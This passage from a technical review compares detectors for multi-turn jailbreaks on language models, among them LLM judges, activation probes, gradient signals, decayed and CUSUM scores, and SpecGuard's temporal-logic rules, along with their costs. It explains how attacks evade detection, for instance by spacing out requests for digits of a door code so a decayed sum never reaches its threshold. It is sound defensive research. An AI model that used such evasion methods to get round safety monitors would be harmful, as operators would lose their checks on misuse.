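The two-level detector's F1 is 0.9394, 0.07 higher than the 0.8691 reported for Claude Opus 4.7, and its false-positive rate is half as high. The real lead in F1 is probably about 0.10, because the two scores appear to be calculated differently. The detector's score is for jailbreaks only, while Opus's matches an average of two F1 scores, one for jailbreaks and one for safe conversations. Opus's published recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) give an F1 of 0.84 for jailbreaks.

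In the Llama rows, a judge that read the whole conversation and took a majority of three checks (for manipulative intent, possible harm and known jailbreak patterns) got almost the same result as one that read the last four messages. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading more of the conversation, but Llama was not a good judge even when it read all of it.

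An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, shows where the detector's advantage comes from:

| Second level | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compares summaries and returns to tokens | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Returns to tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing the messages accounts for most of the recall. Rereading the tokens adds little recall but nearly halves the false positives. This may be because an ordinary tutorial also moves from simple questions to specific ones, and only the wording distinguishes it from an attack. Averaging has the lowest recall because it gives a harmful message no more weight than a greeting.

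### Who built the test

Hu and colleagues assembled the test themselves and generated 3,211 of its 5,856 jailbreaks (55%). Their detector's training data contains the same kinds of attack, including gradual escalation and a single hostile message inserted late in a harmless chat. They removed test conversations that shared an opening, an ending or certain complete messages with the training set. This keeps copied conversations out of the test, but conversations from similar generators can still share a style. The detector could learn that style from its training data, which Claude was not trained on.

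Much of the harmless material in both sets comes from the same public collections, although the paper calls the evaluation out-of-distribution. The paper also reports a single recall figure for all sources combined, so readers can't tell whether the detector found nearly all the generated attacks but far fewer of the independent ones.

The test barely measures whether detectors catch harmful requests split into harmless-looking steps. Only one of its sources, with 94 conversations, is devoted to such requests. Another 729 jailbreaks each contain one hostile message in an otherwise harmless conversation, and a guardrail that inspects single messages might catch that message.

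The comparison also scores each conversation only once, after it has ended. The paper defines a score for every turn and an early-warning rule, but its main results don't show how soon the detector would have acted. The figures are good evidence that a small specialised model can beat a large general one on attacks like those in its training data, but an operator can't use them to predict recall on a different service.

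### Signals learned on single prompts

Other detectors use the main model's activations, which are the vectors each layer produces as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate, for example, whether the text is harmful. Researchers usually train probes on single prompts, so it is an open question whether they still work in multi-turn conversations.

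In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for RR, the hardened version that Li and colleagues had also attacked. They trained the probes on replies to single prompts, using 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples. On new single-turn examples, the probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate.

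The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful reply fixed, and varied how many earlier turns the model received. As they added turns, the probes classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop at the first added turn. The harmless-looking history had changed how the model represented the same words. Five handmade conversations are too few to estimate a probe's recall, but they do show that near-perfect accuracy on single prompts doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on conversations.

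*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tests a different signal with many more conversations. Its detector, GradSafe, attaches the start of an agreeing reply to the user's text and computes the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect its error in predicting that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. GradSafe stores the average direction $g$ for a set of harmful prompts and scores new text $x$ by

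$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta} L(x \oplus r,\, r),\; g\big),$$

where $r$ is the agreeing reply, $x \oplus r$ is the text followed by that reply, $L$ is the model's prediction error on $r$, and $\theta$ contains the weights that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. The closer the two directions are, the higher the score.

The researchers scored each conversation by moving a window over the user's messages and keeping the highest score from any position. A window of one scores each message alone. They also scored all the user's messages joined together. The attacks were the 537 MHJ conversations and 149 successful Crescendo conversations. The harmless set was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, with lengths matched to MHJ. The table gives AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

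| Attacks and main model | One message | Three messages | Seven messages | All joined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.316 |
| MHJ, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.555 | 0.591 |

On MHJ with the Llama model, more history made detection worse. At a threshold that flags 10% of harmless conversations, recall was 50.8% with single messages and 32.0% with all messages joined. The researchers attribute this to dilution, because each harmless message moves the gradient away from the stored direction. But on Qwen, every setting was close to chance and joined messages did best, so an operator can't assume that the best window size for one model will be best for another.

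The detector does worse than chance on Crescendo because most successful attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations. The user messages in these attacks are neutral and polite, and the harm appears in the assistant's replies, which the detector never reads. The experiment therefore shows that adding more user messages can hurt a signal learned on single prompts, but it doesn't show that reading the full conversation would.

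The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more. The three-message window distinguished MHJ jailbreaks from 183 short synthetic conversations with an AUROC of 0.984, but the AUROC fell to 0.761 when the harmless conversations were real ones from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the WildChat ones. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the researchers found some jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample and kept them, but the templates are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

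### When history helps

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, obtained the opposite result with a separate encoder. They trained it to place harmful and harmless texts far apart, grouped each kind into clusters, and labelled new text by the nearest cluster centre. Their multi-turn test has 896 conversations. Its attacks replace words using a cipher and spread the instructions over several user messages, so one message alone may mean very little.

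Under the any-turn rule, accuracy was 77.2% when the detector read only the current user message and 89.3% when it read all user messages so far. Most of the improvement came from fewer false flags, while the share of missed attacks fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. Some of the gain may have come from the threshold, which the researchers had set on complete prompts, because accumulated messages resemble those prompts more closely than a single message does. Reading the history wasn't enough by itself, since a conventional classifier with the same encoder flagged every conversation whether it read only the current message or all of them.

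Husieva and Alvarez compared signals from single prompts and from conversations directly. For each of their three models, they averaged the activations for harmful inputs, subtracted the average for harmless ones and used the resulting direction as a detector:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

One direction came from 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless goals, each presented as a single prompt. Crescendo and two other attack programs then generated conversations about the same goals, and the last user message of each conversation was used to find another direction. The researchers tested the directions on 50 new harmful goals and 50 harmless ones.

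The direction from conversations separated the two kinds best overall and was more consistent across the model's layers. Separation also improved from early to late turns. The researchers suggest that late messages may simply be more explicit, in which case part of the improvement would come too late to be useful. A direction learned from one attack program worked less well on the others, especially when X-Teaming was involved, so a detector trained on conversations from a single attack may miss other attacks.

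These findings fit those of Bullwinkel and colleagues. A history that makes a reply look harmless to a probe trained on single prompts may still contain a signal that a probe trained on conversations can use. However, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* found no benefit from a multi-turn reference direction, though it was a pilot with only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. Husieva and Alvarez also used generated harmless conversations, so the separation they found between attacks and harmless ones could shrink on real traffic, as the gradient detector's did.

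Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, measure how activations move during a conversation. They train a linear probe to recognise attempts to obtain private information, with the score

$$s(p) = \langle a(p), w \rangle,$$

where $a(p)$ is the model's activation at the end of prompt $p$ and $w$ is the learned direction. Their "activation velocity" then tracks the cumulative drift toward a violation across turns. This could suit a secret like the door code, where each request moves the conversation slightly closer to disclosure. The researchers also found that the direction depends on the context. A probe trained for one privacy rule may therefore not work for another, and an operator with several kinds of secret might need several probes.

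### What each design needs

Gradient and activation detectors are practical only for operators who run the main model, because an ordinary chat interface doesn't expose the model's internals. The other designs work with any model if the application passes them the conversation. All of these detectors need realistic harmless conversations for setting a threshold.

| Design | Access to the main model's weights | Training conversations | Context length |
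|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | None | None | Policy and full prefix, up to the judge's limit |
| TrajSafe | None | Simulated conversations | Full prefix, up to the monitor's limit |
| Two-level detector of Hu and colleagues | None | 98,626 labelled conversations | Newest 24 messages, 256 tokens each |
| Encoder with clusters, from Qiu and Li | None | 624 labelled examples in the multi-turn test, plus 864 for choosing settings | User messages so far, up to the encoder's limit |
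| Gradient detector | Full access, to compute gradients | None; a set of harmful single prompts gives the reference direction | One user message or more, up to the main model's limit |
| Activation probe | Enough to read activations | Labelled prompts or conversations for each model | No separate input; it uses what the main model has already read |

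## Detectors that carry a score or a state from turn to turn

A detector can keep a small record of the conversation and update it at every turn instead of rereading the earlier messages. The record may be a single number, a graph of what the user has mentioned, or a list of events that have already happened. It lets the detector connect the newest turn to earlier ones even when the earlier text no longer fits in the detector's input. But anything the detector missed at the time is also missing from the record.

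### Combining turn scores

Suppose a scorer gives five successive turns the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and an ordinary harmless turn scores 0.1. The operator wants to flag this rise without flagging harmless conversations just because they are long.

The maximum is 0.5. A detector that uses the maximum reaches any threshold on the same turn that a message-level rail with that threshold flags a message, so the maximum adds nothing to that rail.

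The mean score is 0.3, lower than either of the last two scores. An attacker can lower it further by adding harmless turns, and five more bring it down to 0.2.

The attack's running sum reaches 1.5 and never falls, but twenty harmless turns at 0.1 each add up to 2.0. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags every harmless conversation that goes on long enough.

A decayed sum reduces the old total before adding the new score. With $r(t)$ as the score of turn $t$ and a decay factor of 0.8,

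$$S(t) = 0.8\,S(t-1) + r(t).$$

| Turn | Score | Decayed sum | Decayed sum if every turn scores 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.34 |

If every turn scores 0.1, the sum never exceeds 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, however long the conversation lasts. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags the conversation with rising scores at turn four, when no turn has scored above 0.4.

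Decay also means that a visitor can avoid a flag by spacing out requests. Suppose that each request for a digit of the door code scores 0.3. If the visitor makes six requests in a row, the sum reaches 0.89 at the fourth, and the detector flags the conversation. If the visitor asks four ordinary questions between requests, the sum never reaches the 0.8 threshold, and the visitor gets all six digits. A slower decay would keep earlier scores in the sum for longer, but it would also raise the level that harmless conversations reach.

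### Why averages fail

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives a short proof that averaging turn scores isn't enough. If every turn has the same score $s$, then for any weights $w_i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i s\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = s,$$

so twenty suspicious turns score the same as one. A weighted average also can't exceed the highest turn score. At a given threshold, it therefore never flags a conversation in which a message-level rail would have found nothing.

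Corll's alternative is for proxies, programs between an application and its model that have to decide without calling a language model. Text patterns score each turn, and the conversation's score is

$$\text{highest turn score} + 0.45 \times \text{share of turns that match a pattern} + \text{bonuses},$$

with a cap of 1 and a flag at 0.7. The bonuses are for matches in several categories, rising scores and near-repetition of the same message. Four turns at 0.5 have an average of 0.5 but score 0.95 under this formula.

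The share of matching turns is an average, so harmless turns still dilute that part of the score. As written, the formula also gives 0.95 to a conversation whose only turn so far scores 0.5, so a proxy that applied it from the start would block some first messages. Recall also depends on the setting of 0.45. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 on the tuning data increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because persistent attacks in two low-scoring categories then reached the threshold exactly.

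In the final test, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Both figures probably overstate its performance, because Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences that fit the detector's own categories and excluded real conversations with any turn marked as toxic. On SafeMTData, a public set of attacks that use harmless-looking language, recall was 0% with both the average and the new formula. The patterns don't match such messages, so the turn scorer produces no signal for any aggregation method to use.

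### A running sum with a learned scorer

SafeDream addresses both problems, with a scorer that learns from labelled conversations and a sum that subtracts what harmless turns normally contribute. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a series of measurements:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa).$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the turn's risk in log-odds, and $\kappa$ is its average in harmless conversations. Applying the same rule to the plain scores in the example, with a baseline of 0.1, gives 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the five rising turns, a total of 1.0, and zero for twenty harmless turns.

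This total doesn't fade during turns that score exactly at the baseline. The six door-code requests at 0.3 would each add 0.2, no matter how many ordinary questions came between them. But real harmless scores vary, and if the baseline is exactly their average, chance alone will eventually push a long enough harmless conversation over any threshold. A higher baseline makes this rarer, but then ordinary turns reduce the total, and the contribution of earlier requests fades again.

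SafeDream obtains the risk score from the main model's activations:

1. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B in the tests, reads the conversation up to the newest user message. The detector takes 3,584 numbers from one layer and compresses them to 69.
2. A small network turns the 69 numbers into a risk score, which updates the running sum. If the sum reaches the alarm threshold, the system refuses to reply.
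3. If the sum is high but still below the threshold, another small network predicts how the 69 numbers would change over the next three turns. It simulates eight continuations with attack messages and eight with harmless ones. A large gap between the two groups also raises an alarm.

The table shows results on three sets of multi-turn attacks, with false positives counted per conversation. The lead is the average number of turns from the first alarm to the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful.

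| Test set | AUROC | False-positive rate | Lead, in turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XGuard-Train | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| SafeDialBench | 0.912 | 6.6% | 1.20 |
| SafeMTData | 0.915 | 8.0% | 1.06 |

Five guardrails that judged each turn separately had false-positive rates of 11.5% to 23.8%, and on average they first flagged the conversation after the harmful reply. TARS, a method that retrains the main model, had fewer false positives than SafeDream on all three datasets, but its first flag came, on average, no more than 0.55 turns before the harmful reply.

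Yan and colleagues matched the harmless conversations to the attacks by topic, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous subjects. They used cross-validation, so the test attacks probably resembled the training attacks. An operator needs access to the model's activations, and the published results cover only one model.

### Scores that combine several judgements

THRD needs no training or access to activations. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, ask a language model three questions: how risky the current message is, whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and whether the last reply might help someone cause harm. The first answer is a number $R_i$ from 1 to 5. The other two are yes-or-no judgements, which THRD combines into a history score $H_{i-1}$ and carries into the next turn:

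$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right) H_{i-1}.$$

The history counts in full when the current message scores 1, by half when it scores 3 and not at all when it scores 5. Because this decay depends on the current message, old evidence doesn't fade with time. THRD adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns. It refuses at scores above 3.5 and lets the model answer under extra safety constraints at scores between 2.0 and 3.5.

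THRD carries little information from turn to turn, but it still rereads the whole history to check for harmful intent. This check takes most of its 15 to 22 seconds per turn.

The researchers tested THRD against two attack programs, X-Teaming and Tempest, on two open models. Attacks succeeded 73–100% of the time without a defence and 0.2–4.0% with THRD. In one X-Teaming test, removing the history judgement raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, and removing the reply judgement raised it to 17.1%.

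By contrast, attack success stayed below 2% with all seven formulas the researchers tried for combining the answers. This suggests that the judgements matter more than the formula used to combine them, but the researchers compared the formulas only on Tempest, the easier attack to stop. Two defences that judged every turn separately also kept Tempest's success rate below 7%, while X-Teaming succeeded against them 17.5–86.2% of the time.

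The reply judgement runs after the user has received the reply, so it can affect only the next turn. In the door code example, a warning based on the sixth digit would come too late.

THRD's false positive rate in real conversations is unknown. The researchers measured false positives with XSTest, a set of harmless single prompts that sound dangerous. Refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the other. A single prompt has no history, so XSTest barely tests the part of THRD that carries information between turns. It also can't show how many harmless messages THRD would refuse after a mistaken refusal, since one refusal makes it refuse everything else the user says in that conversation. Without this rule, attack success in the same X-Teaming test rose only from 1.6% to 5.2%, so an operator of a general assistant might reasonably leave it out.

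Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, cite Corll's argument and avoid a combined score altogether. Their system asks a separate model four questions, and any one bad answer blocks the turn:

- Would answering the request provide something harmful?
- Does the user claim a role or permission to unlock a restricted answer?
- Does the conversation escalate, or split a harmful task across turns?
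- Is the candidate reply harmful?

The third question requires the full transcript, so this system rereads the conversation instead of carrying a score. In tests on three sets of 50 conversations, it reduced attack success rates from 10% to 0% for Crescendo, from 30% to 2% for SafeMTData and from 74% to 14% for MHJ. It blocked all 50 Crescendo conversations, although only five of them had produced anything harmful without a defence.

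Guida and colleagues' version of THRD let through 20% of the SafeMTData attacks and 40% of the MHJ attacks. It leaves out the reply judgement, which made a large difference in THRD's own tests, so the comparison doesn't show that the Cognitive Firewall's four separate gates beat a combined score. The Cognitive Firewall refused 8% of XSTest prompts. Guida and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure false positives on harmless multi-turn conversations, where each turn has up to four chances of being blocked by mistake.

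### A graph of what the user has mentioned

A single score can't record which earlier message a new one refers to. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-Guard, which keeps that information in a graph. For every user message, G-Guard extracts the people, objects and ideas mentioned and links them to each other and to the message. It then merges the result with the graph from earlier turns. This can connect a late message that mentions only "that system" to a harmful term from the start of the conversation, if the extraction step recognises the reference.

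A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then classifies the newest message. To help the network, G-Guard finds the most similar question in a database of labelled single questions and adds that question and its label to the graph.

The researchers used a program called ActorAttack to expand single questions into conversations. G-Guard had 79% recall and 76% accuracy on the conversations built from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Half of that set appears to be harmless, since Llama Guard found no attacks in it and still had 50% accuracy. If so, G-Guard flagged about 27% of the harmless questions, far too many for most services. It reached 96% recall with no false positives on questions generated by GPT-4o. It also had a perfect result on HarmBench, but that test seems to contain no harmless questions, so it can't be used to measure false positives.

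The database contributed more than the graph. Without the database, accuracy on JailbreakBench was 53%, barely above chance. The database's questions come from the same sources as the tests, so unless Huang and colleagues kept the two separate, G-Guard may sometimes have found the exact question an attack was based on.

G-Guard reads only user messages, so the digits in the door-code replies would never enter its graph. When the graph grows too large, G-Guard keeps only the parts linked to the messages it rates most relevant. The researchers warn that this can remove evidence when an attack spans many turns.

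### Rules about the order of events

The scores and the graph record how suspicious a conversation looks, but an operator may want to forbid a specific sequence of events, such as a refusal followed by a renewed request and then detailed help. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents violations as formulas about the order of events and checks them mechanically as the conversation proceeds.

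SpecGuard first gives each turn any of 15 labels that apply. Each label describes a limited fact, such as "the user pursues a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue", "the reply contains procedural detail" or "the reply is an effective refusal". SpecGuard identifies an attack only through a rule that combines several labels.

The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. SpecGuard needs two of its operators. $\mathbf{F}p$ means that $p$ is true at some turn, and $\mathbf{X}p$ means that it is true at the next one. One of the ten published rules is

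$$\mathbf{F}\big(H \wedge \mathbf{X}(C \wedge A)\big).$$

The conversation breaks this rule if the user pursues a harmful objective ($H$) at some turn and, at the very next turn, asks to continue ($C$) and receives detailed help without a refusal ($A$). Software turns the formula into a small machine with three states:

- **Waiting:** The last turn did not contain $H$.
- **Pending:** The last turn contained $H$. If the next one contains $C$ and $A$, the machine moves to "violation". If it contains $H$ again, the machine stays here. Otherwise, it goes back to waiting.
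- **Violation:** The sequence is complete, and no later turn can undo it.

Four of the ten published rules concern a single turn and need only two states, while the other six concern two consecutive turns and need three. Every rule requires evidence from the assistant's reply, so a harmful request can't break one by itself.

In live use, SpecGuard holds back each new reply while it tries the next step of every machine. If none reaches "violation", the system releases the reply and saves the new states. Otherwise, it withholds the reply and keeps the old states, so the conversation can continue. After a mistaken flag, the user therefore loses one reply, unless the operator chooses a harsher response.

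The published machines store information only from the previous turn. To connect turns that are further apart, the labelling code tracks earlier objectives and adds a label when the user returns to one, so some of the detector's memory is in this code rather than in the rules.

### A rule for the door code

None of the ten published rules counts digits, so the front desk needs its own rule. A two-turn rule against giving out digits in consecutive replies isn't enough, because the visitor could get around it by asking about opening hours after every digit.

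Let $d_i$ be true at any turn whose reply gives the $i$th digit. The forbidden outcome is

$$\mathbf{F}d_1 \wedge \mathbf{F}d_2 \wedge \mathbf{F}d_3 \wedge \mathbf{F}d_4 \wedge \mathbf{F}d_5 \wedge \mathbf{F}d_6.$$

Each digit appears at some turn, in any order and at any distance from the others. A stricter formula could require the digits to appear in order. Its machine would need only seven states, but the visitor could evade it by asking for the last digit first.

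The formula without a fixed order needs a record of exactly which digits the assistant has given out. Six yes-or-no entries have $2^6 = 64$ possible combinations, so the machine has 64 states, though the program stores only six bits. In outline:

```
given = empty set        (saved with this conversation)

for each candidate reply:
    new = given, plus any positions this reply discloses
    if new contains all six positions:
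        withhold the reply
    else:
        release the reply
        given = new
```

| Turn | Candidate reply contains | Positions given after the turn | Action |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | First digit | 1 | Release |
| 2 | Second digit | 1, 2 | Release |
| 3 | Opening hours | 1, 2 | Release |
| 4 | Fourth digit | 1, 2, 4 | Release |
| 5 | Third digit | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Release |
| 6 | Sixth digit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | Release |
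| 7 | Fifth digit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | Withhold |

After turn seven, the visitor still needs at most ten guesses. The same six bits are enough for a stricter rule, such as withholding any reply that would bring the total to three positions.

To express such a rule, a programmable guardrail language has to store a variable for each conversation that persists between turns. It also has to run the rule on each reply before release, and update the variable only if the user receives that reply. Without that variable, it has to reread the full history at each turn to work out the positions again.

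The line about "positions this reply discloses" is the hard part. A bare digit is ambiguous, so the program that labels it must also read the question. If the visitor asks only for "the next one", the program must also know which digit came last.

### How well the published rules work

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 recorded dialogues. The false-positive rates below are per conversation. The column for same-turn rules is derived from the number of detections that the other six rules added.

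| Test set | Recall, same-turn rules | Recall, all ten rules | False-positive rate, all ten rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 97.1% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 88.3% | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 79.8% | 90.7% | 3.6% |

The six rules about consecutive turns are useful. They detected 172 more violations in the English dialogues, with 14 more false positives, and 184 more attacks in SafeMTData, with 5 more false positives.

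Most of SpecGuard's lead over other guardrails, however, comes from its labels and the way its rules combine them within a turn. Four guard models that judged each turn separately had a recall of at most 62.7% on any of the three sets, and SpecGuard's same-turn rules alone exceeded that on all three. None of the four models read the whole conversation, so the test can't show whether SpecGuard does better than a detector that does.

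The false-positive rates may not hold for ordinary traffic either. SafeDialBench consists of dialogues built around attacks, and a dialogue counts as harmless here if the assistant committed no violation. Many of these harmless dialogues are probably failed attacks, which could draw more flags than customer conversations do. In SafeMTData, the positive cases include attacks that ended in a refusal, so a flag there doesn't always mean the assistant did something wrong.

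### Readable rules, unreliable labels

When SpecGuard flags a conversation, it reports the rule, the turns involved, the labels and the text behind each label. A reviewer can see, for example, which phrase got turn four labelled "procedural detail", decide whether that was right, and correct the rule or the label. SafeDream's 69 numbers can't be reviewed in this way.

Li and colleagues also prove that each machine reaches "violation" exactly when the labelled conversation satisfies its formula. In a check on 5,000 random label sequences, all 1,652 explanations reproduced the violations they described. These guarantees don't cover the labelling itself, so a wrong label leads to a wrong verdict and an explanation that is consistent with that label.

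SpecGuard assigns labels using 52 fixed text matchers, which look for word lists, patterns and features such as numbered steps, plus six more that connect a request to earlier turns. Fixed matchers are fast and always give the same text the same labels, but an attacker may avoid them by rewording a message. The tests used recorded dialogues, so no attacker could try this. A language model, which SpecGuard doesn't use for labelling, could recognise more wordings, but its errors would be harder to predict.

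Missed labels affect a rule more when it requires more of the events. Suppose a labeller recognises each disclosed digit 95% of the time, independently. The probability that it recognises all six is $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$, so the rule that requires the complete code misses about a quarter of attacks. A rule that requires any four of the six digits triggers in 99.8% of attacks, usually before the code is complete.

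Requiring several events also protects harmless users. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of ordinary replies as disclosures, a rule that requires just one disclosure flags about 18% of harmless conversations with twenty replies. A rule that requires disclosures of four different digits would almost never flag one if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since a visitor who asks for several room numbers could trigger the same mistake each time.

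SpecGuard never revises a label based on later messages. If an early request looks harmless and its purpose becomes clear only five turns later, the record still has no entry for it. A judge that rereads the conversation can reinterpret the request once its purpose is clear. An operator who relies on stored events can recover some of this ability by also saving the text and having a judge reread it when a rule is close to completion.

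## The cost of reading more context

A guardrail that rereads the conversation at every turn processes the early turns many times. Suppose that a conversation has $n$ turns of $m$ tokens each. A guardrail that reads each turn once processes $nm$ tokens. One that reads the full prefix every time processes $m$ tokens at the first turn, $2m$ at the second and $nm$ at the last, for a total of

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{mn(n+1)}{2}.$$

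Over 20 turns of 500 tokens each, a guardrail that inspects only the newest message reads 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads 105,000. For $n$ turns of equal length, the ratio is $(n+1)/2$, so it grows from 10.5 at 20 turns to 50.5 at 100.

These totals leave out the guardrail's instructions, which it also reads at every check. A policy of 1,000 tokens raises them to 30,000 and 125,000, so with a policy that long, checking the full prefix takes only about four times as many tokens. Checking the prefix both before and after each reply nearly doubles the number of tokens reread.

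### What prompt caching saves

A language model computes intermediate results for every token it reads. Prompt caching stores these results and reuses them when a later request begins with the same text. According to *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), this avoids reprocessing the conversation history without changing the model's output.

As of June 2026, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, twice the normal price to store it for an hour, and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. In the 20-turn example, storing 10,000 tokens at the five-minute rate costs as much as 12,500 ordinary tokens, and reading back 95,000 costs as much as 9,500. The total of 22,000 is about a fifth of the cost without caching. But the cost of reading back still grows with the square of the conversation's length. At 100 turns, the guardrail's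 input costs as much as 310,000 ordinary tokens with caching, compared with 50,000 if it reads each turn only once.

Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* says stored text can be reused only if it is identical, meets a minimum length, and is called again within the storage period. If a user always takes more than five minutes to reply, the operator pays the storage price for the whole prefix at every turn. The total is then equivalent to 131,250 tokens, more than without caching. *PATTON* (2026) describes a similar problem for operators who run their own models, whose servers discard stored turns when memory runs short and have to compute them again.

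*Mirage* (2026) explains that two requests can share stored results only for an identical stretch of text that starts at the first token. The guardrail's prompt should therefore begin with the policy, continue with the conversation in order and end with the question. A timestamp or running score at the top would change at every turn and prevent the guardrail from reusing stored results for anything after it.

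Caching doesn't reduce the computation needed to write an answer, so a judge that reasons at length before each verdict still has to generate all of that reasoning. A separate guard model can't use the main model's stored results, because each model computes its own. Caching also leaves the output unchanged, so a guardrail that misses a violation in a long conversation will still miss it.

### Delay before the user sees a reply

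*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses to check each message before an agent starts work and each reply before the user sees it. The target was to finish at least 90% of these checks within 100 milliseconds. The guard model answers with a single token, so it spends nearly all its time reading. About 93% of what it reads is a fixed preamble shared by all requests, and caching avoids most of the work of processing that preamble. In tests on one processor with 5 to 50 requests per second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds.

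This guardrail checks single turns, and Pal and colleagues don't claim that it protects against multi-turn attacks. Adding the conversation history would be harder to do efficiently, because each conversation needs its own space in the cache, unlike the shared preamble. The history could also exceed the guardrail's length limit. Pal and colleagues capped the input at 4,096 tokens in their tests, and in production the guardrail rejects the 2.1% of requests that exceed its cap. With 500-token turns, a full-prefix guardrail with a 4,096-token cap would reject every conversation at the ninth turn, even without counting the policy.

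Assistants often stream their replies, so the user sees the beginning while the model is still writing the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, calculated how much delay a guardrail adds to an average reply of 160 tokens, using a guard model that takes 36 milliseconds per check:

- A single check at the end adds 36 milliseconds. But if the operator withholds the reply until then, a model that writes 40 tokens per second keeps the user waiting four seconds for the first word.
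- Pausing the model for a check after each of 16 short chunks adds 576 milliseconds.
- Checking each chunk while the model writes the next one adds 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second the model outpaces the guardrail, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

Checking during generation is clearly the best of these for the user. However, the results come from a simulation in which the guard model read only one query and one reply, and each check could take longer in a long conversation. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that when a guardrail is slower than the main model, the user sees text at roughly the guardrail's pace.

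*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) avoids rereading within a reply. It reads the policy and prompt once, then updates an internal state with each new token, which takes 22 to 24 milliseconds per token. That is just fast enough for a model that writes 40 tokens per second. If the model writes 80 per second, the user would see only about 42 per second. The time per token stayed constant in the tests, but they covered only about 1,500 tokens of context.

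### Long inputs also reduce accuracy

Guardrails can become less accurate as they read more. Chen and colleagues, who had hidden harmful passages in Wikipedia text, repeated their test with real chats from WildChat as the surrounding text. Average recall across six guard models fell steadily:

| Length | 256 words | 512 words | 2,048 words | 8,192 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
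| Recall | 68.7% | 59.3% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |

By turn 20 in the example, the prefix contains 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words. The check at this turn costs the operator more than at any earlier turn and is less likely to detect a single harmful message.

Chen and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by splitting the text into chunks and flagging it if any chunk looked harmful. On the chat data, this raised average F1 from 0.47 to 0.71. Their method first checks the whole text and uses chunks only if that check finds nothing, so it reads most texts twice. It also repeats the policy for each chunk. With a 1,000-token policy and 500-token chunks, one verdict on the 10,000-token prefix could take 41,000 tokens without caching. Strengthening the parts of the guard model that focus on harmful passages instead raised F1 to 0.59 with almost no extra computation, but the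 operator needs access to the model's weights.

A message-level rail alongside the full-prefix judge gives much of the same benefit with fewer tokens, because the rail checks each message only once. In the example, the rail adds 10,000 tokens over the whole conversation, less than a tenth of what the uncached full-prefix check uses.

### Windows, summaries and less frequent checks

The simplest way to read less is a sliding window, which keeps only the newest turns. With a four-turn window, the guardrail reads 37,000 tokens over the 20-turn conversation, but each piece of a split request drops out after four turns.

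At Anthropic's prices, the window also costs more than the cached full prefix (22,000). When the oldest turn drops out of the window, all the text after the policy shifts, so the guardrail can't reuse the cached results for that text. The full prefix stays cheaper in conversations of up to 53 turns. If a conversation is too long for the guard model, the operator can drop old turns in batches, so that the start of the text stays the same between cuts.

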